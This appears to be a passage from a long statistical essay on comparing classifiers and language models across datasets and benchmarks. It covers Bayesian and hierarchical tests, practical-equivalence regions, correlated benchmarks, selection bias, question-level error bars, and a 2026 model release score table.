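The conclusion changes when single datasets are counted instead of pairs. AODE leads by more than a point on 24 datasets, naive Bayes leads by more than a point on three, and the two models are within a point of each other on 27. The tutorial also describes a Bayesian sign test, which works on single datasets. Applied to the published differences with the same prior and region, it gives practical equivalence the highest probability, about 0.7.

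The two tests disagree because AODE's leads are skewed. Its average lead is 1.9 points, above the one-point threshold, but its median lead is 0.7, below it. Whether AODE's improvement matters therefore depends on whether the user cares about the average lead or the lead on a typical dataset.

In the last row of the table, the Wilcoxon p-value of 0.463 and the probability of 0.77 for J48 are nearly the same evidence, since 1 − 0.463/2 = 0.77. They can seem to disagree because a p-value of 0.463 is usually taken to mean that the data do not separate the models, while a probability of 0.77 looks like moderate support for J48. The region has almost no effect here because naive Bayes and J48 often differ by more than a point, in either direction.

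### The hierarchical model

The signed-rank methods treat a noisy lead from a tiny dataset like a precise one from a large dataset. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, which Corani wrote with Benavoli, Demšar and two others, removes that limitation by working with all the cross-validation results. It has two levels:

- On dataset i, the cross-validation results scatter around the true lead δ_i. Each dataset has its own amount of noise, and the model allows for the correlation between overlapping folds with Nadeau and Bengio's approximation.
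- The true leads δ_i scatter around an overall average δ₀, with a between-dataset spread σ₀. They follow a Student distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but makes extreme values more likely, so one unusual dataset has less influence on the average.

The model estimates both levels together, so the results on one dataset affect the estimates for the others. It pulls each measured lead towards the overall average, an effect called shrinkage. In a simplified version with equal noise on every dataset, the estimate is

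estimated lead = w × measured lead + (1 − w) × average lead

where w = σ₀² / (σ₀² + s²) and s is the standard error of a measured lead. Take the spread of 1.5 points and noise of 2 points used earlier for the text datasets. Then w is 0.36, and B's lead of 3.5 points on support tickets shrinks to about 2.3, because the average lead is 1.7. Large measured leads are often partly luck, and shrinkage corrects for that.

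To check this, Corani and colleagues simulated pairs of models whose true differences were close to 0.5 or 2 points. Ten rounds of ten-fold cross-validation estimated each difference with a typical error of 1.9 points, about as large as the larger differences. Shrinkage reduced the error to 1.3 points with five datasets and 1.1 points with 50.

To reach a verdict, the model predicts the lead on an untested dataset. A program draws 4,000 plausible combinations of average, spread and shape from the posterior. For each draw, it finds whether the next lead is most likely to fall above, inside or below the region. As with the signed-rank test, the reported probability of each outcome is the share of draws in which that outcome is the most likely.

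The hierarchical model gives a probability of 0.72 that AODE is practically better than naive Bayes, while the signed-rank test gives 0.90. The text of *Time for a change* puts AODE ahead in "almost 100%" of cases, but its table gives 0.72. The two methods differ more on AODE and J48. The signed-rank test gives a probability of 0.91 that AODE is practically better, while the hierarchical model splits the probability almost evenly between AODE being better and the two being practically equivalent. The tutorial attributes such disagreements to noise in the cross-validation estimates, and prefers the hierarchical model because only that model accounts for the noise. The hierarchical model takes about three minutes on 54 datasets, while the signed-rank test takes under a second.

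### Simulations with a trivial difference

Corani and colleagues also compared the hierarchical model with the Wilcoxon test on simulated models whose true differences they knew. They ran each setting 500 times, and the figures below are for 50 datasets.

| True typical difference | Wilcoxon test finds a difference | Hierarchical model finds practical equivalence | Hierarchical model finds a practical difference |
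|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5% | about 70% | 0% |
| 0.5 points | about 25% | about 40% | 0% |

The Wilcoxon test rejected the null hypothesis more often as the number of datasets grew, although the difference stayed trivial. By the power formula used earlier, a test that rejects in 25% of runs with 50 datasets would reject in about 73% with 200. These rejections aren't false positives, because a difference of 0.5 points is not zero, but few users of a model would ask whether the difference is exactly zero.

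The hierarchical model was more cautious, which reduced its power. When the true difference was 1.5 points, just outside the region, it detected the difference less often than the Wilcoxon test. Above 2 points, the two performed about equally well. These runs also favoured the model somewhat, because the simulated differences followed the kind of distribution it assumes.

A further experiment without that advantage compared a linear classifier with a decision tree on artificial data, where the linear classifier was better by 2 points on average. With 36 datasets at a time, the Wilcoxon test was significant in 28% of runs, and the hierarchical model gave at least a 95% probability that the linear classifier was better in 27.5%. In another 44% of runs, the model found this at least three times as probable as either alternative, which Corani and colleagues count as positive evidence or better.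 In 2%, the evidence wrongly favored equivalence.

That looser standard has a drawback that did not show up in the experiment, because one classifier really was better. Suppose two models are equally good overall but, like naive Bayes and J48, differ by several points in both directions on individual datasets. The posterior probability that the leading model is better is about 1 − p/2, as in the table. It exceeds 0.75, or odds of three to one, whenever p is below 0.5, which happens half the time when the models are equally good.

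### Where should the region end?

The Bayesian verdicts depend on the chosen width of the region within which two classifiers count as practically equivalent. Corani and colleagues use one point of accuracy, arguing that small gains in an experiment rarely survive in practice, where the data change over time and training samples may be biased. They call this a sensible default and suggest showing how the results change with other widths. For J48 and its grafted variant, halving the width leaves the probabilities unchanged.

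Wainer (2016), in *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets*, tried to measure how large a difference must be to matter in practice. Wainer split each dataset in half, trained every classifier on one half and tested it on the other, then swapped the halves. For the three best classifiers on each dataset, the median change in error rate between the two rounds was 1.12 percentage points. The median gap between the error estimated by cross-validation and the error on new data was 1.34 points. Wainer took the smaller figure as the threshold, since a user can expect to gain or lose about that much whenever the data change.

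Random forests had the best average rank (3.04), followed by support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel (3.36) and gradient boosting (3.41). Support vector machines of this kind separate classes with a curved boundary, and gradient boosting adds decision trees one at a time to correct earlier mistakes. The Nemenyi test found no significant differences among the three. A Bayesian analysis of variance then gave the probability that each pair was practically equivalent:

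| Pair | Region ±1.12 points | Region ±0.56 points | ±1.12 points, model that tolerates outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, support vector machine | 0.83 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Random forest, gradient boosting | 0.74 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Support vector machine, gradient boosting | 0.64 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Halving the region of practical equivalence lowers the probability of the strongest equivalence claim to about 0.5. Replacing the normal distribution with a Student distribution makes all three claims certain. Wainer preferred the normal model as a precaution, but both models describe the same 115 datasets, and a reader who saw only one column of the results would be too confident or not confident enough.

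A stronger objection to the threshold is that it depends on the size of the datasets. Much of the change between two halves of a dataset comes from chance differences in which items they contain. The median half in Wainer's collection had 349 items, and a classifier with a true error rate of 10% would show a median change of about 1.5 points between two test sets of that size through sampling alone. Larger datasets would give a smaller threshold, but a half-point gain would be just as useful to the user. This noise also tends to affect competing classifiers alike when they are tested on the same items, and it averages out over many datasets. The threshold therefore measures how hard a difference is to detect on one small dataset rather than how little it matters.

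Wainer (2022) raised further problems with a fixed region of one point in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*. One point matters much more at 98% accuracy than at 79%, which also makes average scores hard to interpret. Nobody had proposed regions for other common scores, such as AUC. The Bayesian signed-rank test also analyses each pair of models separately, so comparing many models brings back the problem of multiple comparisons. *Time for a change* argues that the region limits false alarms, but Wainer notes that this argument is not widely accepted.

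Wainer's alternative counts wins. In the Bradley–Terry model, every model has an ability, and A beats B on a dataset with probability

ability of A / (ability of A + ability of B)

Two models are practically equivalent if this probability is between 0.45 and 0.55, whichever score is used. Wainer calls these limits somewhat arbitrary. They also make equivalence hard to show. LightGBM and XGBoost, two versions of gradient boosting, split 20 datasets almost evenly, with nine wins, eight losses and three ties, but the probability that they are equivalent was only 0.49. By ordinary sampling theory, it would take about 385 datasets, even with a perfectly even split, for a 95% interval for the win rate to fit between these limits.

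Counting wins also discards the size of the gains, which is why J48 and its grafted variant looked so different. Wainer therefore suggests treating a lead as a tie when it is small relative to the variation between cross-validation folds. On one dataset, for example, LightGBM scored 52.5% and XGBoost 52.4%, while each model's score varied by two or three points from fold to fold.

### Priors and their influence

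The prior in the Bayesian signed-rank test, which takes the form of an artificial dataset, matters little when there are many real datasets. The probability that AODE is better than naive Bayes stays between 0.89 and 0.90 whether the artificial dataset shows no lead or an extreme lead for either model. With 54 real datasets, the artificial one has less than 1% of the total weight on average. With the five datasets of a typical machine-learning paper, it would have 9%.

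The hierarchical model is more sensitive, particularly to the prior on how often extreme leads occur. For hidden naive Bayes against J48, one reasonable prior gives a probability of 0.95 that hidden naive Bayes is practically better, and the more flexible prior that Corani and colleagues recommend gives 0.87. A researcher who decides at 0.95 could therefore reach a verdict with the first prior but not the second. This is no worse than the sharp cutoff at p = 0.05, but the analyst must also justify the choice of prior.

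### Using the region without Bayesian statistics

Significance tests can detect equivalent models, although *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* states that they cannot. The paper correctly argues that running the Wilcoxon test once against a difference of +1 point and once against −1 point doesn't help, because failing to reject either hypothesis proves nothing. An equivalence test reverses the hypotheses, taking as its null that the difference is at least as large as the threshold. If a researcher can reject both a difference of +1 point or more and a difference of −1 point or less, they can conclude that the difference lies in between. Wainer described such tests in 2016 and noted in 2022 that computer scientists rarely use them.

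A confidence interval gives the same result. If the whole 90% interval lies inside the region of practical equivalence, the two models are practically equivalent at the 5% level. For AODE's small but significant lead on the hepatitis data, the 90% interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.4 points, so the data show that AODE is better there and that the improvement is trivial.

The same approach works across datasets. Inverting the Wilcoxon test on the 54 published differences between naive Bayes and AODE gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.1 points for AODE's typical lead, defined as the median of the average leads over all pairs of datasets. The interval excludes zero but contains the one-point border, so AODE is better, but the data don't settle whether it is better by enough to matter. For this comparison, the interval is more useful to a reader than a p-value of 0.0000016 or a probability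 of 0.90, because anyone who prefers a border of half a point or two points can check it against the interval without repeating the analysis.

The hierarchical model still has an advantage over a single interval because it weighs each dataset by its precision and improves the estimates for individual datasets. Random-effects meta-analysis gives medical statisticians similar benefits without priors, by combining trials of different precision while allowing their true effects to vary.

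Few researchers have adopted the Bayesian tests, even though Demšar's co-authors published free software for them in R and Python. Recent papers such as *Beyond IID* still use Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction, probably in part because reviewers expect p-values. Setting a region of practical equivalence also takes more commitment than setting a significance level, because researchers have to decide how large an improvement must be to matter and defend that choice. Those who would rather not choose can report one model's lead over the other on each dataset, with an interval for the typical lead, and let readers decide how large a lead matters.

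## Do the chosen datasets represent anything beyond themselves?

Like all of Demšar's tests, the interval of 0.7 to 2.1 points for AODE's typical lead over naive Bayes assumes that the 54 datasets are independent draws from some larger collection. But researchers use datasets that other people have published instead of sampling them this way. Some of these datasets closely resemble one another, and developers have often tuned their methods on them for years.

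### Related datasets count for less

In the invented table of six text datasets, B led on five, and the sign test gave p = 0.22. If the researcher listed the support-ticket dataset four more times, B would lead on nine of ten and p would fall to 0.02, even though the copies add no new information. Similar datasets have the same effect to a lesser degree.

Suppose that the leads on N datasets all have variance v and that every pair of them has correlation r. The variance of the average lead is then

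v/N × (1 + (N − 1)r)

Independent leads would give v/N, so the N datasets carry as much information about the average as

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones. For 20 datasets with r = 0.2, this effective number is 20/4.8, or about four. Eighty more datasets of the same kind would raise it only to 4.8, and no quantity of them could take it past 1/r = 5.

The paired t-test goes wrong here because it estimates the noise from the scatter among the leads. Related datasets have similar leads, so the scatter shrinks while the true uncertainty of the average grows. With 20 datasets and r = 0.2, the test would give a significant difference between two equally good models about 40% of the time instead of 5%. With 100 datasets the rate would be about 70%, so adding more related datasets makes false positives more common.

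A researcher can't estimate r from a single comparison, because each dataset supplies only one lead, but can often see which datasets belong together. Suppose 20 datasets form five families of four, with a correlation of 0.6 within each family and none between families. The average correlation over all pairs is then 0.095, and the effective number of datasets is about seven. The cautious solution is to average the leads within each family and test the five averages, much as researchers already average over cross-validation folds. With only five averages, the two-sided Wilcoxon test can't reach the 5% level. That strictness seems justified, because 20 datasets of five kinds provide little evidence about a sixth kind.

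The effective number of datasets also depends on the claim. Twenty datasets of English film reviews could count as 20 draws for a claim about English film reviews, but as little more than one for a claim about text classification.

Language-model benchmarks overlap a great deal. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, measured how many separate abilities a set of benchmarks distinguishes. They break the variation in models' scores into independent axes and compute

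1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is one axis's share of the variation. The result is 1 if a single axis explains everything and 6 if six axes matter equally. For the six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of 4,576 models, it is 1.7. Two of the six, BBH (reasoning puzzles) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions), correlate at 0.96. Labels are a poor guide to such overlap. A leaderboard for function calling, in which models have to issue commands to other software, lists 20 categories that collapse into seven groups.

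This measure differs from the effective number in the formula above because it squares the correlations, so 20 equally variable benchmarks that all correlate at 0.2 would count as 11 instead of four. It also uses correlations between scores, while the formula uses correlations between leads. When a leaderboard includes both tiny and very large models, the large ones do better on nearly everything, and that alone raises the correlations between scores. The MATH benchmark and the reasoning benchmark MuSR correlate at about +0.5 across all 4,576 models, but at −0.64 in a selected group of 188. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to model size. Someone comparing two strong models of similar size therefore can't take r from the whole leaderboard.

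### Who chose the datasets?

An author who proposes a new method usually also picks the datasets. Suppose the new method and the old one are equally good, and the author runs both on 12 datasets but reports only the eight that favour the new one most. To pass the sign test on eight datasets, the new method must win on all of them. If the datasets were fixed in advance, this would happen by chance in one of 256 experiments. The selective author needs only eight wins among the 12, which happens in 19% of experiments. Demšar's experiment deliberately included a milder version of this bias.

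Authors who never drop a dataset still inherit their field's choice of benchmarks. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argued that a method has to suit the accepted benchmarks before anybody will regard it as good. Their example is GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. They checked the papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and all of them used it. Seven of GLUE's eight tasks involve judging how two or more pieces of text relate to each other. This format favours Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, because they can compare every word of one text with every word of the other. A lead across GLUE's tasks could therefore partly reflect this format, and no statistical test across the eight tasks could reveal that.

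Dehghani and colleagues also recomputed published rankings with different sets of tasks. SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, has eight tasks, which can form 70 sets of four. Across those sets, six of about 55 models came first at least once, and the top three appeared in almost 60 different orderings. On a collection of 19 image tasks, the ranking of 32 models on a single task had an average rank correlation of only about 0.60 with their ranking on the whole collection, and for some tasks the correlation was negative. On Long Range Arena, which tests models on long inputs, four of the published rankings each leave out one of five tasks, and three different models come first in them. Some of this instability must come from near-ties. Many of the SuperGLUE models were variants of one architecture and presumably had similar scores, so almost any change of tasks would reorder them.

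Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested how much language model rankings change when the benchmark questions change. They used the models of half the developers to find questions on which no family of related models does unexpectedly well or badly for its general ability. They then rescored the other developers' models on those questions, keeping the mix of topics and difficulty the same. On five benchmarks, the new rankings had a rank correlation of 0.900 to 0.948 with the old ones, which means that about 3% to 5% of pairs changed places. Nearly tied pairs could still swap, so Zheng and Yang recommend that anyone who reports a gap of less than one point also show that it survives a change of questions.

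The mix of subjects in a test set also affects how models rank. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) built test sets of 1,000 questions in four ways: at random, balanced by subject, and with the subject proportions of two existing evaluations, MixEval and Chatbot Arena. Over 100 simulations, the leaderboard stayed broadly the same, but individual models moved up or down and some pairs swapped order. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites Hardt as saying that model rankings were surprisingly stable from one dataset to another when image recognition revolved around ImageNet, but are much less stable on today's benchmarks that combine many tasks.

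### Years of reuse

Developers also learn from the test sets themselves. Suppose somebody submits 100 sets of random answers to a benchmark of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, seeing only the score of each set. They then flip every answer in the sets that scored below 50% and take a majority vote over all 100 sets. The vote will score about 53%, although no knowledge of the subject went into it. In general, the unearned gain grows with √(i/N) for i submissions and N questions. Real developers don't submit random answers, but they copy the settings of earlier winners and start from their trained models, so each new entry builds on thousands of earlier evaluations on the test set.

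The evidence that Dehghani and colleagues review suggests that reusing the same datasets does less harm than it could in theory. Several studies collected new test items for well-known datasets and found little overfitting to the old ones, and an analysis of classification contests on Kaggle found no significant overfitting. Those studies address whether a score holds up on new items of the same kind. They don't show that a method a field has refined on 100 particular datasets would keep its lead on the next 100, which is the kind of claim that tests across datasets are supposed to support.

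Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues object to reading p-values as predictions mainly because it is hard to name a population from which benchmark scores could be a random sample. In a classical experiment, the researcher chooses the treatments before collecting fresh data, whereas in benchmarking, researchers choose algorithms and settings because they do well on the benchmark and then report results on that same benchmark. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues still consider the p-value a useful measure of how far two columns of the score table diverge.

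I think they concede slightly too much, because a small p-value also rules out one explanation of the table. On their 108 time-series datasets, MultiROCKET beats ResNet on 78 and loses on 24. If the two were interchangeable and a coin toss decided the winner on each dataset, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million experiments. This reasoning assumes that the tosses are independent, but not that the datasets come from any population. Other explanations remain possible, including that MultiROCKET's developers fitted it more closely to this archive.

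A non-significant result is easier to interpret when the new method was tuned on the benchmark. Tuning should favour the new method, so if its lead over an untuned rival is still not significant, there is little reason to expect a clear lead on other datasets. To support a claim about new datasets, the developers would have to finish the models first and then score them on datasets they had not used in development.

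### How much should each benchmark count?

A test that counts every dataset equally weights each kind of task by how many datasets it has. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, BBH and MMLU-Pro count separately even though they rank models almost identically, so whatever they both measure counts double. When Sha and Zhao weighted the six benchmarks at random, the top model changed 38% of the time. The leader under equal weights ranked only 441st on MATH. Sometimes no weighting can represent every benchmark well. In one group of 188 models, MATH and MuSR correlate at −0.64, so no average with positive weights can correlate above 0.42 with both.

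Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, tried to reduce the influence of repeated benchmarks without throwing any away. They collected 5,371 scores that developers had published for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. These scores cover only 10.3% of the possible pairs of configuration and benchmark, because most developers report only a few benchmarks.

The first puts easy and hard benchmarks on a common scale. For each benchmark, a curve gives the expected score of a model with ability θ:

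expected score = Φ(a(θ − b))

Here b is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. If every strong model scores close to 100% on a benchmark, it gives little information about the strong models but can still distinguish the weak ones.

The second part sets the weights. A language model converts each benchmark's description into a vector, and each pair of benchmarks gets a similarity between 0 and 1. A benchmark's weight is 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to all the benchmarks, itself included. Five identical listings would each get a weight of about 1/5, so together they would count as about one benchmark.

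To test this, Lin and Lin took eight of the benchmarks in turn, added four exact copies of each, and measured how far the models moved in the ranking. With their method, the average shift was 0.63 places, compared with 1.95 when every listing had equal weight on the same ability scale and 5.9 when they averaged standardized scores. When the copies had reworded descriptions, the average shift was still under one place. The method doesn't remove the problem entirely, since one model moved 44 places when they added exact copies and another moved 55 when they added reworded ones.

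The advantage depends on how many of the models that reported the original also have scores on the copies:

| Models with scores on the copies | Average shift, equal weights | Average shift, similarity weights |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.95 | 0.63 |
| 75% | 1.61 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 0.68 | 0.76 |

In the last row, the similarity weights do worse than equal ones. The original and its four copies each get a fifth of one benchmark's weight, so if a model has a score on the original but not the copies, the original has only a fifth of the influence it should have on that model's rating. Lin and Lin fixed this by computing the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks it has scores on. This cut the shift in the last row to 0.15.

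Similarity weights make a ranking resistant to copies, but not necessarily more accurate. Lin and Lin also hid some of the benchmarks and checked how well the ranking from the rest predicted the order of the models on the hidden ones. For models with at least three scores on a standard set of ten benchmarks, the average rank correlation was 0.839 with similarity weights and 0.840 with equal weights. Using all the available benchmarks instead of only the standard ten helped more, raising the correlation from 0.804 to 0.839. However, some of the published scores come from different test settings. When Lin and Lin removed 38 benchmarks with unresolved differences in settings, the gain from using more benchmarks was smaller and no longer significant after correction.

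The weights can't replace an estimate of r either. On a separate collection of 143 tasks, Lin and Lin found no clear link between how similar two tasks' descriptions were and how strongly their results correlated, after allowing for general ability. Two benchmarks with similar descriptions can therefore still give largely separate evidence. The method can also use only the scores that developers chose to publish, and the unpublished ones may be worse.

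### Index scores and office work

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index, using response curves similar to those above. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks but trailed 164 to 167 on software engineering, so a different mix of tasks could have put Fable first. The overall gap is also small compared with shifts in the index itself, and Epoch's newsletter of October 23, *The Epoch Brief* by Mantell and Stewart (2026), puts Fable 5.1 at 166 rather than 164.

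Epoch also tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research and writing short articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders use a checklist of what they would expect from an employee, and a model's score is the share of items its work satisfies. In October, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both averaged 65% on 11 tasks, in line with their similar index scores. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer versions of both, along with four other models. None of the six, including the two that lead the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

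A model can therefore lead a broad index and still fall short on work outside it. Eleven tasks are also few for telling similar models apart. With an average lead of 10 points over 11 tasks, a paired t-test would find a significant difference only if the leads on individual tasks had a standard deviation below about 15 points. The October tasks fell into five categories, and if tasks within a category behave alike, so that only the five category averages count as independent, the limit drops to about 8 points.

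Epoch's tasks aren't a random sample of its work either. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, so the remaining tasks lean towards those that are hard for models. The checklist items also differ in difficulty, and much of a model's 65% may come from the easier ones. For a research group whose work resembles Epoch's, these few tasks are still probably a better guide than the index. An employer with different work would learn more by grading both models on a dozen of its own tasks.

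## How well supported are claims that a new language model is better?

When a developer releases a new language model, the announcement usually includes a score table like Demšar's, but the developer trains the model only once, so there are no overlapping folds. The sample size for one benchmark is its number of questions, often hundreds or thousands. The table typically compares the new model with its predecessor and two or three rivals, so correcting for multiple comparisons reduces statistical power only slightly. Not every model has a score on every benchmark.

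This makes it much easier to tell whether B beats A on one benchmark than it was for Demšar's decision trees. It doesn't help establish that B is better on benchmarks in general, because the table may cover only ten benchmarks, and the developer chose them.

### Testing the questions of one benchmark

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from an unlimited supply of similar questions. The measured score then estimates what the model would get on the whole supply, and it has a standard error like any other estimate. Miller illustrates the method with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought:

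| Benchmark | Questions | Galleon | Dreadnought | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 5,000 | 65.5 | 63.0 | +2.5 | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 83.6 | 86.7 | −3.1 | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 75.3 | 78.0 | −2.7 | −6.1 to +0.7 |

Since both models answer the same questions, the researcher can subtract their scores question by question. With d_i for the difference on question i and n for the number of questions, the paired standard error is

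SE = √(Var(d) / n)

and the 95% interval is the average difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the 200 film reviews at the beginning, where B led by 2.5 points, the standard error is also 2.5 points, so the interval runs from about −2.4 to +7.4.

Readers of a published table rarely have the answers to each question, but they can get the same result from the two models' own standard errors and the correlation r between their scores:

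SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

On MATH, each model's score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, and the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions is 0.5. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 0.96 points for the difference between them. Comparing the models question by question reduces this to 0.68 because it accounts for some questions being harder for both models. Miller recommends that developers publish the correlation along with the scores.

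The number of questions a benchmark needs follows from the same quantities. To detect a true difference δ with 80% power at the 5% level, Miller gives

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here ω² measures how much the true difference between the models varies from question to question, σ² is the randomness in one model's answers to the same question, and K is how many times each model answers it. With ω² = 1/9 and no randomness in the answers, detecting a difference of three points takes 969 questions. If each model answers each question once and σ² is 1/6 for both, a value Miller uses elsewhere, it takes about 3,900.

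Some evaluators try to remove the randomness by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Miller advises against this because it can change the score. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between one third and 1 across the questions. It averages 67% at the normal setting. At temperature zero, the same model always gives its likelier answer, and its average rises to 75%.

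### Questions that come in groups

MGSM consists of 250 problems, each translated into several languages. A model that can't solve a problem in one language will probably fail in the others too, so the 2,500 questions are far from independent. The clustered version of the paired standard error allows for this:

SE = (1/n) × √(T_1² + T_2² + … + T_C²)

where C is the number of groups and T_c is the sum of d_i − d̄ over all the questions in group c. If the ten deviations in a group are all +1, the squared sum is 100. If they are independent, it averages 10, the same as adding up ten separate squares.

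On MGSM, Dreadnought's lead of 2.7 points is not significant when clustering is taken into account, because the standard error of the difference is 1.7 points. If clustering is ignored, the standard error is about 0.95 points and the lead appears significant (p = 0.005). Miller also measured the effect of clustering on real results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error of a model's score is three times the ordinary one, so the questions carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. RACE-H, another reading test, has about three questions per passage, and clustering raises the standard error by only 10%.

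### Several models on the same questions

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* extends Miller's approach to any number of models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* writes the score of model m on question i as

s = μ + α_m + δ_i + γ

where μ is the overall average, α_m is how far the model is above or below it, δ_i is how easy the question is, and γ is the rest. This is the repeated-measures ANOVA that Demšar considered, with questions in place of datasets. For two models, its F statistic is exactly the square of Miller's paired t.

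In the simulation described earlier, uncorrected tests of four equally good models gave at least one false positive in 19% of experiments. The Bonferroni correction reduced this rate to 4.2%. The omnibus test alone gave a false positive in 5.2% of experiments.

The paper then analyses six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, stratified across its 14 subjects. Their accuracies run from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differ significantly before Bonferroni correction, and three after it. With a paired standard error of 1.28 points, a gap has to exceed 2.5 points to be significant in a single test and about 3.8 points to be significant after the correction. The largest gap between neighbours in the ranking is 1.6 points, so no model is significantly better than the one just below it.

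Two defensible analyses of the same answers give different results for one of the three surviving pairs, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B, which are 3.8 points apart. The difference is significant in the first analysis, but the second, a mixed-effects model that also includes subjects, gives p = 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033.

The larger problem with the mixed-effects model is that it gives each subject a single effect shared by all six language models, which cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's. The resulting standard error, 1.30 points, is almost the same as the paired standard error without clustering. For differences between language models, the mixed-effects model therefore doesn't generalise Miller's clustered formula, although the paper presents it as doing so. On MGSM it would miss the correlation that changed the conclusion. To capture such correlations,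 it needs another term that lets each language model's strength vary from group to group.

The *evalci* software library reanalyses a table of nine models' accuracies on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight pairs of models adjacent in the accuracy ranking do not differ significantly: GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B (1.3 percentage points apart), Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B (1.0), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o (0.8).

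These three pairs are closer to significance than they appear from the count, since each gap would pass a single test at the 5% level by the ordinary formula. Answers to individual questions were not public, so *evalci* rebuilt the data from the overall accuracies and ran unpaired tests. If the models' scores had a correlation of 0.5, as in Miller's MATH example, paired tests would make all three differences significant even after Holm's correction. *evalci* acknowledges that its count is an upper bound. These apparent ties may therefore be due more to the lack of published answers than to the number of questions.

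### What a narrow interval covers

Miller's super-population contains questions like those in the benchmark. With 500,000 MATH questions, the interval for Galleon's lead would shrink to about a quarter of a point, but it would still apply only to problems of that kind. It wouldn't show which model writes better programs, because adding questions to one dataset doesn't reduce the variation between datasets.

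Miller goes too far in suggesting that, because only Galleon's lead on MATH is significant, a careful analyst would lean away from Dreadnought as the better model overall. Dreadnought's leads on the other two benchmarks are slightly larger, and combining those two leads gives a p-value of about 0.03 in its favour. The MATH result is significant partly because MATH has so many questions. Three benchmarks with conflicting results aren't enough to determine which model is better at coding and mathematics in general.

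Benchmarks on the same subject can also differ greatly. On RoboDojo Sim, a robotics benchmark that Anthropic ran itself, its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%. On another robotics benchmark, AA-Robotics, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the newer GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Fable 5.2, by 79 to 75. The newer GPT model may explain part of the reversal. Even so, nobody could have predicted the deficit on AA-Robotics from an interval around the 35-point lead on RoboDojo Sim.

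### A release table worked by hand

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced "improvements in areas like coding, reasoning, and vision". Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The score table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model's product page, covers 14 benchmarks. Three have a score only for Mythos, and a fourth, WANDR, has scores only for Anthropic's models. The other ten have scores for Fable 5.2 and at least one of two rivals, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. All scores are percentages, and the ranks order Fable's leads over Carbon by size.

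| Benchmark | Fable 5.2 | Carbon | Lead over Carbon | Rank | Astra | Lead over Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 49.1 | 41.1 | +8.0 | 5 | 42.8 | +6.3 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 69.9 | 61.2 | +8.7 | 6 | 65.5 | +4.4 |
| AutomationBench (business tasks) | 51.4 | 53.9 | −2.5 | 2 | 41.4 | +10.0 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research) | 74.6 | 64.8 | +9.8 | 7 | 68.1 | +6.5 |
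| OSWorld 2.1 (computer use) | 89.3 | 81.5 | +7.8 | 4 | 79.5 | +9.8 |
| AA-Briefcase (office work) | 66.1 | 61.8 | +4.3 | 3 | 52.0 | +14.1 |
| Chartography (reading charts) | 73.4 | 72.5 | +0.9 | 1 | 71.0 | +2.4 |
| RoboDojo Sim (robotics) | 64.9 | — | — | — | 29.8 | +35.1 |
| Remote Labor Index (freelance work) | 41.3 | — | — | — | 20.8 | +20.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 74.2 | — | — | — | 57.2 | +17.0 |

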